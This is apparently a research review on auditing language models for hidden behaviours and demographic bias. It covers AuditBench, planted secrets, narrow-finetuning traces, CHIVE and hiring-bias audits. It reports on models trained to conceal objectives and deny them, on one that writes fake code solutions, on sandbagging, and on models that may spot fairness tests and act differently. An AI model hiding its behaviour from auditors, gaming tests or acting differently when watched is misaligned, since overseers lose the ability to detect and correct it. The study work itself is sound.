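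The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target and change the target's general instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to submit its ten guesses. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 on every model. For nine of the configurations, the table gives the percentage of runs in which one of the guesses was right.

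| Extra tool | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0 |
| Sampling the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Choosing the start of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| None (ordinary chat only) | 35.5 |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3 |

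The three best tools are black-box. They make the model continue plain text, write the user's side of a conversation, or finish a reply whose first words the auditor has chosen. All three take the model out of the situation in which it learned to hide its behaviour. The techniques helped when a second model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned all the results, but not when the agent had to write the prompts itself. The gain therefore seems to come at least as much from the number and variety of prompts as from the techniques.

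Most of the gain came from the models trained on documents, where text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs. This isn't very surprising, because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own misconduct may well write another one when continuing plain text. A real model probably wouldn't have acquired its faults by training on descriptions of them. Black-box tools also don't always perform best. In another auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

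The five white-box tools helped most on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They raised the average success rate on this group from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations with the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations. The models trained on conversations with the stronger training were the hardest group, and no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat on them by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group is most like a future model with a real hidden objective.

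These averages can hide large effects on single behaviours. One model is sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. The agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent kept asking about AI policy until the bias appeared. Other tools did even better on this model: activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and two of the black-box tools with helpers in 15. The researchers had developed their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the result may somewhat overstate how well all of them work. Averaged over behaviours, SAEs gave little benefit in any group.

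The ranking is already out of date, because *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report behaviours they have learned, and this method outperformed every black-box and white-box tool in the original comparison. But the method learns from other models with planted behaviours, so planting affects how the tool is trained as well as how it is tested. *WaXup* (2026) tests a related method on AuditBench's second set of 56 models, which are based on the smaller Qwen3 14B. It found that the standard version quickly memorised its 520 training models.

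Every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour, and the scoring doesn't penalise the agent for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. In a real audit, this false positive rate might matter as much as the success rate, especially given the false confessions that honesty steering produced.

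### Evidence that did not become findings

Some tools produced good evidence in separate tests, but the agents still failed to identify the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons, and the simplest is that agents didn't use the tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agents never called it. When they could choose the start of a reply, they often chose words the model was likely to say anyway.

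Tools could also distract the agents from better lines of inquiry. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with only ordinary chat, and about half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Agents found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, but in only 37 with Petri's transcripts. However, Petri raised detection of another behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, from 17 runs to 41. An auditor with both sets of results would do better than one who relied on either alone.

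Finally, agents sometimes had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, as with the model that writes fake solutions to programming problems. This also happened with black-box evidence. One model becomes drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on. The agents mistook this for flattery, even though Petri's summaries described the change.

A low score on the benchmark can therefore mean that the tool gave no useful information, or that Claude Haiku 4.5 couldn't use the information it gave. A stronger agent might learn more from the same SAE. This distinction matters less in a bias audit with a named attribute, because the auditor can skip most of the steps where these agents failed.

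### A secret about the user's gender

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) run a test in which the hidden knowledge is a demographic attribute. They trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to act as if every user were a woman, or every user a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. In one training example, the user asks how much iron they need each day, and the answer is 18 mg in the female version and 8 mg in the male version.

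They planted two other kinds of secret. One model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Another receives an encoded instruction, such as to reply in Polish, and follows it without revealing it. To check that the training had worked, they gave the models tasks that required the secret, and all the models did much better than untrained ones.

The auditor here is a small language model that is given one exchange, the output of one tool and the kind of secret to look for, and then guesses the secret. Gender has two possible answers, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the results for exchanges in which someone asks for the secret directly. The figures for the word and gender are percentages of correct guesses, and those for the instruction are similarity scores out of 100 for the best of five guesses.

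| Tool | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Similarity to word vectors | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| SAE feature labels | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Choosing the start of the reply | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| Sampling the user's messages | 7 | 97 | 98 |

The logit lens converts an activation from a middle layer into the words the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. The similarity tool compares the activation directly with the model's own vectors for words. No white-box tool was best in every setting. For gender, SAE labels worked much better than the other white-box tools, perhaps because an SAE trained on general text has many features related to men and women. The two black-box tools did even better, but almost no tool recovered the secret word from a direct question.

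White-box tools did much better on the secret word when the auditor saw a normal exchange in which the model gave a hint. The auditor guessed the word in 42% of cases from the hint alone and in 84% with the logit lens as well. Cywiński and colleagues think a model can refuse a direct question without activating the secret, leaving the tools little to detect. For gender, SAE labels worked about equally well on ordinary questions, with the auditor correct in 85% of cases, compared with 52% without a tool. Accuracy was 50% when the labels came from the original Gemma's activations instead, which is good evidence that the tool was detecting the planted secret rather than a general association.

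Like this auditor, a bias auditor often starts out knowing that gender is the attribute and needs only to find out what the model does with it. SAEs were useful under these conditions and much less useful in *AuditBench*, where the agent had to work out what kind of secret to look for. The studies differ in many other ways, but their results are consistent with the tools being more useful when the auditor already knows which variable to examine.

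Special techniques are less necessary when a model's ordinary answers reveal what it is hiding. A fairness auditor, for example, could ask the model about iron and learn from the answer which gender it had assumed. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person might uncover their models' secrets through a longer conversation, which makes it hard to show that anyone needs the techniques.

### Traces of narrow training

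In an earlier draft of the study, the training data for the word and gender models contained almost nothing except the secret, and white-box tools did unrealistically well on the secret word. The published version corrects this by using ten times as much unrelated conversation as material on the secret.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, explain how such flattering results can arise. They ran 10,000 unrelated texts through a model before and after planting, and averaged the difference between its activations at each of the first five tokens:

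δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

Both versions process the same texts, so the topics largely cancel out, and δ contains whatever the training adds regardless of topic. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, δ decoded into words such as "culinary". When the researchers steered the model with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about baking.

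An AI agent that saw these results and could send five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 models. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even with fifty prompts. Agents with the results also did better on details, scoring at least four out of five for 30% of the models, against 1% for agents without them.

The likely cause is overfitting. Every training text is about the same subject, so the model can reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the planted model's activation along δ with the original model's. The planted model became worse at predicting its special training texts and, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text during training mostly removed the advantage, though some models then learned the false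 facts less well. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

A tool can find a planted behaviour by detecting that someone recently trained the model on one subject. A hidden objective that developed during broad training might leave no such trace. Most of the tools in *AuditBench* don't compare a model with an earlier version, but Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training may have made their models easier to audit too.

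### One behaviour, many ways to plant it

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that adding unrelated text is not a reliable remedy. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: the false cake facts, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that nearly all of the models showed it about equally often. Differences in the tools' scores would then come mostly from the training method rather than the strength of the quirk.

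The same quirk could be easy to find after one kind of training and nearly impossible to find after another. How the training methods ranked on this depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model. Repeating the training with the data in a different order changed little, so chance is not a good explanation for these differences. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

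The tools usually performed worst when the quirk was planted by the most realistic method. In this method, Szablewski and colleagues changed part of a model's original training data to fit the quirk, then repeated that stage of training instead of adding a special stage at the end. Oracles identified the quirk in only 10.8% of cases. Their average accuracy was also low, at 16.3%, on models that had learned from the answers of another planted model, compared with 41.1% on models that had learned directly. One possible reason is that the second model sees the quirk only within ordinary-looking answers, and so never learns the odd style of the special training data.

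The quirks are harmless and the models have only about a billion parameters, so these percentages may not apply to large models with serious faults. But results vary enough between training methods that a result from only one method is weak evidence about a tool. The best results also generally depended on comparing the model with the planted quirk to its original, and an auditor of a real model may have no version from before the problem began.

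Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, examine a different error, where a white-box tool gets credit for something the auditor could have learned by asking the model. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions about cases described by ten fields. One task is to decide whether to buy a car, given details such as its colour and horsepower. Each model follows a hidden rule that uses between one and four of the fields. A third of the models explain their rule truthfully when asked, a third were not trained to explain it, and a third confidently describe a false rule based on other fields. The auditor sees ten decisions and has to predict the rest.

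Zhong and colleagues derive a limit on how much a tool can add. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. With the best possible use of the information, the gain in accuracy from the tool is at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I, measured with natural logarithms, is the information that W adds about Y once the auditor knows everything else. If the explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero and the tool can't help. If I is 0.005, the tool can add at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points.

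When the models' explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as every white-box tool. When the explanations were missing or false, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. These methods estimate how much the decision would change if a field changed slightly. SAEs and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit, because their output mostly reflected the case's fields and their values, whether or not the rule used them. Probes have a similar limitation, since they can detect information that a model encodes but doesn't use.

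The auditor in *Pando* couldn't choose the cases, though. An auditor who could change one field at a time could directly measure each field's effect on the decision, which the gradients only estimate. Bias auditors do this with matched résumés.

### Planting a bias

A few researchers have planted demographic biases too. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. For each bias, they wrote questions with the relevant demographic detail and matching questions without it, then measured how often the model chose the biased answer to each set.

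The researchers used this counterfactual experiment to select 163 models that had clearly learned a bias. They then gave each model to an AI agent without telling it which bias the model had. The agent could prompt the model, read its reasoning and request output from interpretability tools.

The agents identified race bias most easily, followed by gender and then age. All three white-box tools (honesty steering, SAE features and a refinement of the logit lens) helped the agents identify race bias. On age bias, honesty steering lowered the agent's average score by 0.21 on a scale from one to five. Agents with only black-box access scored higher on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). The hiring models that Karvonen and Marks tested never mentioned race or gender in their written reasoning, so many of the planted biases were probably easier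 to find than the biases in those models. The agents also started with ten answers in which the bias was present, a hint that a real auditor wouldn't have.

Wang and colleagues show that planting a behaviour can damage a model and so change what the tools find. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method, and the logit lens tended to improve most on those that recovered the most general ability. This suggests that planting can make a tool look worse than it is, as well as better. The pattern was less regular for the medical biases. The refined logit lens detected more of the race bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their ability to chat. These are correlations, so they don't show what caused the differences.

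The study also complicates the advice to mix in unrelated data. The medical models had almost no readable trace of their training even without such data. Adding general conversations made their written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's. For example, it used bullet points more often.

An auditor who already plans to test for racial bias gains little from planting one, because matched inputs can measure the bias directly in any model. This is probably the main reason fairness research has needed models with planted behaviours less than alignment research has. A planted bias can test whether an auditor finds the relevant attribute when nobody has named it. If the planted disparity has a known size, it could also show how sensitive the audit is.

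Wang and colleagues have a technique that might help with this second use. They blend the weights of the planted model W₁ with those of the original W₀:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

Lowering q moves the model back towards the original. In one model with an age bias, the rate of biased answers hardly changed until q fell below 0.8, and it was under the researchers' threshold at 0.6 and below. A researcher could lower q in steps to make a series of models with progressively weaker biases, but would have to measure the bias in each one, because it does not shrink in proportion to q.

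Flaws can also be planted without training. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) tests whether GPT-6 Astra can find flaws in models that predict medical outcomes. The researchers added each flaw in the tool through which Astra queries the model and left the model's weights unchanged, so the auditor can't succeed by detecting traces of special training. The audits also include models without flaws, so the researchers can count false alarms. This design would suit a bias audit based on a model's decisions, with a planted rule that lowers one group's scores. It couldn't test a white-box tool, because the planted flaw is outside the model.

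Tests of white-box tools therefore need a bias that is in the model's weights, but a trained-in bias may not closely resemble a natural one. Wang and colleagues planted each of their biases with about 2,000 examples, which taught the model only which answer to choose. A model trained on ordinary text learns about race alongside illness, poverty, policing and many other subjects, which may be why removing the race features had so little effect in Ahsan and Wallace's realistic clinical tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the benefits that tools show in auditing games carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

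## Tests on behaviour that nobody planted

An auditor can change one thing in the input and run the model again to measure whether that thing matters. This gives a known answer even when the behaviour arose in ordinary training instead of being planted. Fairness researchers borrowed this method from social science, and alignment researchers have now used it to test interpretability tools.

### What changing a name can show

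In a correspondence experiment, researchers send out applications that differ only in a detail suggesting the applicant's race or gender, usually the name. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and those with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment, which sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, also found a gap favouring White names, of 1.6 percentage points.

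Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, show why an auditor needs artificial applications. They had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district on a scale of 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White ones if passing required a 5, but less often if a 4 was enough. Neither comparison could show bias, because the groups might have had different qualifications. So they made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, and ran them through eight models. Although the versions of each application had the same qualifications, the models generally rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions higher than the White ones, so qualifications can't explain these differences.

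The researchers also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time. Without this check, a finding of no bias might only mean that the models hadn't recognized the applicants' race and gender.

None of this requires access to the model's activations. The method also works better on models than on people, because the auditor can submit every résumé under both names in separate runs and see both decisions. An employer who had already seen a résumé would remember it and couldn't judge it afresh under another name.

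Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 models with 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The other pairs got the same decision twice and so don't affect the gap, which is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

To test whether the imbalance could be chance, they used McNemar's test:

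χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

If names made no difference, this number would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. The 13 later models had either no significant gap or a gap of at most 3.01 points in favour of Black names. The 3.01-point gap came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose decision differed in 3,643 pairs (15%), though most of these differences cancelled out. Some of the differences may reflect sensitivity to any change of name, which pairs with two White names would have measured.

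Gao and colleagues report a reversal between generations of models, but only one of their models dates from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3.5 and found that it favoured women and minorities. The task might therefore explain the reversal as much as the model's age does.

A correspondence experiment measures the effect of the detail the auditor changes, so it can miss other routes to the same bias. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a system that deletes names and pronouns before the model reads the application. The system would pass a test that only swaps names, although the model could still infer race from the rest of the application. When they removed names, pronouns and similar details from their own applications, the models could still infer race and gender accurately, and the differences in pass rates hardly changed.

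### CHIVE

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, who wrote the hiring study, also wrote *Would this change your answer?* with two co-authors. The paper extends the method to behaviours that nobody chose in advance. Its automated procedure, CHIVE, starts with prompts mostly from real chatbot conversations. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of the answers. For each behaviour, it writes a yes-or-no question to check whether a single answer shows it.

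The investigator then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, one at a time. After each edit, the target answers another 30 times and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference. The names had apparently led Gemma to wrongly treat "max" as the upper limit.

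Each experiment yields a claim that a particular edit changes the behaviour. The researchers count a claim as true if the edit moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the rate moved by at most 15, and they discard anything in between. The wide gap makes sense with so few answers. When a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference in rate between two sets of 30 answers has a standard error of about 13 points, so a shift of 15 points could easily be noise, but a shift of 50 almost certainly isn't.

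To test interpretability tools, the researchers gave these claims to another AI agent, which had to predict whether each one was true. The agent always saw the conversation. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder. If a tool explains why the model behaved as it did, the agent should predict more accurately with the tool than without it.

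The table shows the results for Gemma-3-27B with three different agents. The figures are AUROCs over 1,294 claims, about half of them true.

| Agent | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any agent, and two made Gemini perform considerably worse. The tools didn't help on the second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. The researchers tried more tool calls, more tokens per call and better instructions, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the setup, but none of this improved the results.

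The tools did affect the agents' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8 reversed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and most of the new answers were that the edit would make no difference. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones.

The tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. They did so for only three of 479 sampled true claims (0.6%). Weaker hints appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones in the same sample, but these hints added almost nothing to what the agent could already tell from the conversation.

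Some descriptions were misleading. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", copying the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the agent concluded that Gemma had chosen him for his fame. Without the tool, the agent had leaned towards the right answer.

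The researchers think that tools do better on planted behaviours because narrow training leaves traces that have nothing to do with the prompt and so stand out. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt, and seeing it in the activations doesn't show that it affects the behaviour. Bias auditors face the same problem when a probe finds race in a hiring model's activations.

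### What the CHIVE result leaves open

The agents could read activations but could not steer the model, because changing activations comes close to running the experiment whose result the agent is supposed to predict. This also rules out edits like the ones Karvonen and Marks made to hiring models. The result therefore applies to SAEs and text descriptions as ways of reading a model, not to interpretability as a whole.

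The comparison is also a hard test for the tools, because a capable agent can often guess the cause from the conversation alone. A tool gets no credit for a correct explanation if the agent had already thought of it. This seems to me a fair test of practical value, but it doesn't measure how much information the activations contain, and the researchers say that better tools might extract more.

The choice of claims also affects what CHIVE can detect. An edit that moved a behaviour by 12 points, the largest average gap in the hiring study, would count as having no effect. An average gap of that size could still come from a minority of résumés on which the decision flips completely, and CHIVE could detect those one at a time. But it would miss small, consistent shifts and rare behaviours.

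Anyone who can query the model can answer these questions without a tool, by making the edit. A full investigation by Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $1.90. The researchers use these questions as a stand-in for ones that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised that it was being tested. Failure on the easier questions is a bad sign for the harder ones, but it isn't conclusive, because recognising a test may look different in the activations from being misled by a parameter name.

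Defenders of these tools often say they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which an auditor can then check by other means. The CHIVE researchers tested this with four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a model's behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and asked for five possible explanations. For the model that answered an English message in Russian, Opus 4.5 named the published cause among its first three guesses in 6 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.1 did so in all 10. In each of the other three cases, both models did so in at least 8 in 10 attempts.

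This weakens the argument that auditors need the tool to come up with such ideas. However, someone who already knew the answer wrote the descriptions. All four cases also began with a strange behaviour that somebody had noticed, whereas an auditor looking for a hidden objective may have no behaviour to describe.

The researchers also used CHIVE's results as training data, with more success. They trained two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and both became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. But when they trained one small model on another's results, it predicted the other model's behaviour as well as the other model did. The models had apparently learned general patterns rather than how to report on their own internal states.

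### An audit that found no bias

A measured effect can still depend on how the auditor sets up the test. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on requests for financial help from people whose names suggested different races and genders. The models favoured minorities when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some groups when they ranked several together. When they divided $10,000 among several people, the racial disparity was about $36 if the requests differed only in the person's name and $121 if their content differed too. The models may have recognised the name-only version as a test of bias and split the money equally.

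Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 profiles in each area, put 40 names on each, and sent 40,726 requests in total to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked lists of four, which came in two versions. In the transparent version, one profile appeared under four names. In the disguised version, the four profiles differed in quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and position.

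The study planned 36 comparisons before collecting any data. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and female names with male ones, in three areas and three formats. At the usual 5% level, 36 tests would be expected to produce about two false positives, so the study corrected for the number of tests. No comparison remained significant. In hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

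The ratings are less clear. Black names scored about 0.05 points higher than White names in both hiring and lending, and each result would have counted as significant on its own, so a small preference may well be real. The researchers say the hiring effect falls below their threshold, but they don't claim it is zero.

A null result is useful only if the audit could have detected a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. It measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It measured 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval included zero, and the result for 0.05 was equally uncertain. The largest disparity that Lukk reported in rankings was 0.067 positions, so the analysis is reliable only for effects several times larger than the one in dispute.

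Their better evidence is an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect above a chosen size. In hiring, it ruled out a penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 positions in the rankings. But the researchers needed extra data to reach that precision, and they decided to collect it after seeing their first estimate. In the lending and triage rankings, they couldn't rule out a penalty as large as Lukk's.

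Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's original requests on their five models. The estimates had the same signs as Lukk's, but neither differed clearly from zero. The reversal may come from something about the charity requests, or it may come from Lukk's instruction to put the requests in order, since Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties.

### What the models recognised

When the four applications in a list differed only in the name, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Ties are the obvious answer for applications that are otherwise identical, so the transparent lists can't show whether a model has a preference, let alone whether it spotted the test and hid one.

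In a separate session, the researchers showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for. When given answers to choose from, the models identified 100% of the transparent lists and 70% of the disguised ones as tests of fairness. They also chose this answer for 74% of disguised lists in which all the names came from the same group, so seeing the option probably prompted them to choose it. When the models answered in their own words, they described 89% of the transparent lists and only 2% of the disguised ones as tests of fairness or bias.

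Leading questions would probably cause the same problem when alignment researchers ask a model whether it recognised a test. Even the answers in the models' own words show only a model's later description of a request, and the model may have represented the request differently while answering. A probe or a steering experiment could provide evidence about that representation, which the behavioural audit lacks.

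The order of the applications mattered about as much as race or gender. Being first in a disguised list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, though the difference between the two effects was within the margin of error.

An auditor who changes a name must keep everything else the same, and one of the researchers' own checks almost produced a false finding because it did not. With one rewording of the instructions, applications with Black names got an average rating of 3.01 and those with White names 3.43. But the researchers' schedule had put Black names on weaker applications in this part of the study. On applications that were rated with both Black and White names, the rewording barely changed the gap.

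### Why the hiring results differ

Vohra and Ravikiran's result seems to conflict with Karvonen and Marks's hiring study, in which adding realistic details produced racial gaps of up to 12 points. Differences between the prompts probably explain much of the conflict. Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts were a few plain sentences that mentioned no company and set no limit on how many people could get an interview. Karvonen and Marks also found small gaps with simple prompts, so the two studies agree where their conditions are most alike.

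The models are also about a year newer, and developers may have reduced the bias since. Gao and colleagues found no significant gap in GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, even though their prompts named a real company, job and location. But the prompts didn't describe the company's culture or tell the model to be selective, and no other model they tested had a gap above about 3 points. The GPT-5.4-mini result could therefore be due to the newer model, the prompt or both.

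The studies differ in other ways that might matter. Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés, while Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 synthetic ones. Every prompt in the hiring study included an instruction against bias. Vohra and Ravikiran also turned reasoning off wherever they could. Turning it on for two models reduced the rating advantage for Black names from 0.075 points to 0.009, but this was a small exploratory test.

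Running the hiring study's realistic prompts on the newer models would settle the question directly. Until someone does that, the null result is good evidence about plain prompts but weak evidence about an employer's actual screening system.

Searching for bias gives very different results from testing a prediction made in advance. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, genders and political views and make everyday choices, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. They report 506 scenarios in which the groups chose differently. But when a scenario showed no difference, they could generate a new one up to three times, and they didn't adjust their significance tests for the repeated attempts.

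With four attempts at a 5% false-positive rate, chance alone would produce a false finding about 19% of the time, or for roughly 150 of the 804 combinations of activity and attribute the researchers tried. Chance therefore can't account for most of the 506 findings. But the researchers acknowledge that the total doesn't show how common such bias is. The findings also concern how a model portrays a group, and a model that stereotypes the people it plays might still treat real applicants equally.

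### Demographic bias as a test case for alignment tools

Alignment researchers want to test their tools on faults that arose naturally, that developers tried to remove and that don't appear in the model's explanations. Demographic bias in hiring seems to fit, because developers have an obvious reason to prevent discrimination and the models' written reasoning in the hiring study never mentioned race or gender. Auditors can also measure the effect by changing the applicant's name, which is already part of a real application. Studies of whether models' explanations are faithful usually have to insert an artificial hint, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, and check whether the explanation mentions using it.

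One objection is that the bias may suit the developers. In the hiring study, it always favoured Black and female candidates. A company that expects a scandal if its model discriminates against these groups might accept some bias in their favour as a safety margin, and would not want the model to explain it. If so, the developers had not tried to remove the bias, and finding it is weak evidence that auditors could find faults that developers really tried to train away. The objection could apply even if nobody intended the bias, as long as nobody had much reason to correct it.

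The main reply is that employers can be liable for discrimination in either direction, so a developer that sells to them has a commercial reason to reduce the gap to zero. But the two directions don't get equal publicity. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most large American companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. A developer reading about that case would probably worry more about discrimination against these groups than about discrimination in their favour.

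The bias could also be an unintended side effect of training, which is what alignment researchers want to study. Developers may have tried to correct a bias towards White men in the original training text and gone too far. Or a model trained to write like an educated person on the internet may have picked up that group's politics along with its style.

Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models favoured White names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no significant gap in 2026. This looks more like an overcorrection that somebody later fixed than a bias the company wanted to keep, though the comparison is based on three models of different sizes. Models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu also favoured Black names, and these companies presumably face less pressure from American newspapers. However, they may have trained their models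 on similar text or on the output of American models.

None of this shows how hard any developer tried to remove the bias, so I wouldn't use it as an example of a fault that survived serious efforts to correct it. Researchers can still use the bias to test whether a tool finds a cause that the model's reasoning omits, whatever the developer wanted. None of these studies ran the following test, but researchers could give an agent a hiring model's decision and reasoning for one résumé and ask whether a different name would change the decision. They could then rerun the résumé with that name to get the answer, and see whether an SAE or an activation oracle helped the agent predict it.

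Such a test would need a model that still has the bias, and these models may be getting harder to find. It would also be easier than searching for a hidden objective, because the auditor would already know which cause to look for.

CHIVE can supply other natural cases that avoid the argument over developers' motives. In one, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning described the show as a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

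## What each kind of audit has to prove

A bias auditor usually has to estimate an average, such as how much more often a hiring model accepts résumés with one kind of name than with another, for a given job and prompt. An alignment auditor may have to show that a model almost never does something, even in situations nobody has tried, and this takes different evidence. The division isn't strict, since a regulator may want to know that a hiring tool is fair for every job, and someone who counts how often a model flatters its users is also estimating an average.

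### Sample sizes for gaps and for rare failures

Suppose a model interviews 51% of one group and 49% of another. An auditor who compares two separate sets of applicants needs this many in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two interview rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.4998 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 per group. Detecting a 1-point gap would take four times as many.

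Matched résumés need far fewer. If D is the share of pairs in which the two names get different decisions and g is the gap, the number of pairs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (D − g²) / g²

When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, 5.8% of the pairs got different decisions. At that rate, an auditor needs about 1,130 pairs to detect a 2-point gap. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 15%, which raises the number needed to about 3,000. An auditor can run either test in an afternoon. The formula assumes that every pair uses a different résumé. Running 12 profiles under many names, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, measures the gap precisely for those 12 profiles but much less precisely for applicants in general.

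An alignment auditor who sees no failures at all can still draw only a limited conclusion. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p ≈ 3 / n

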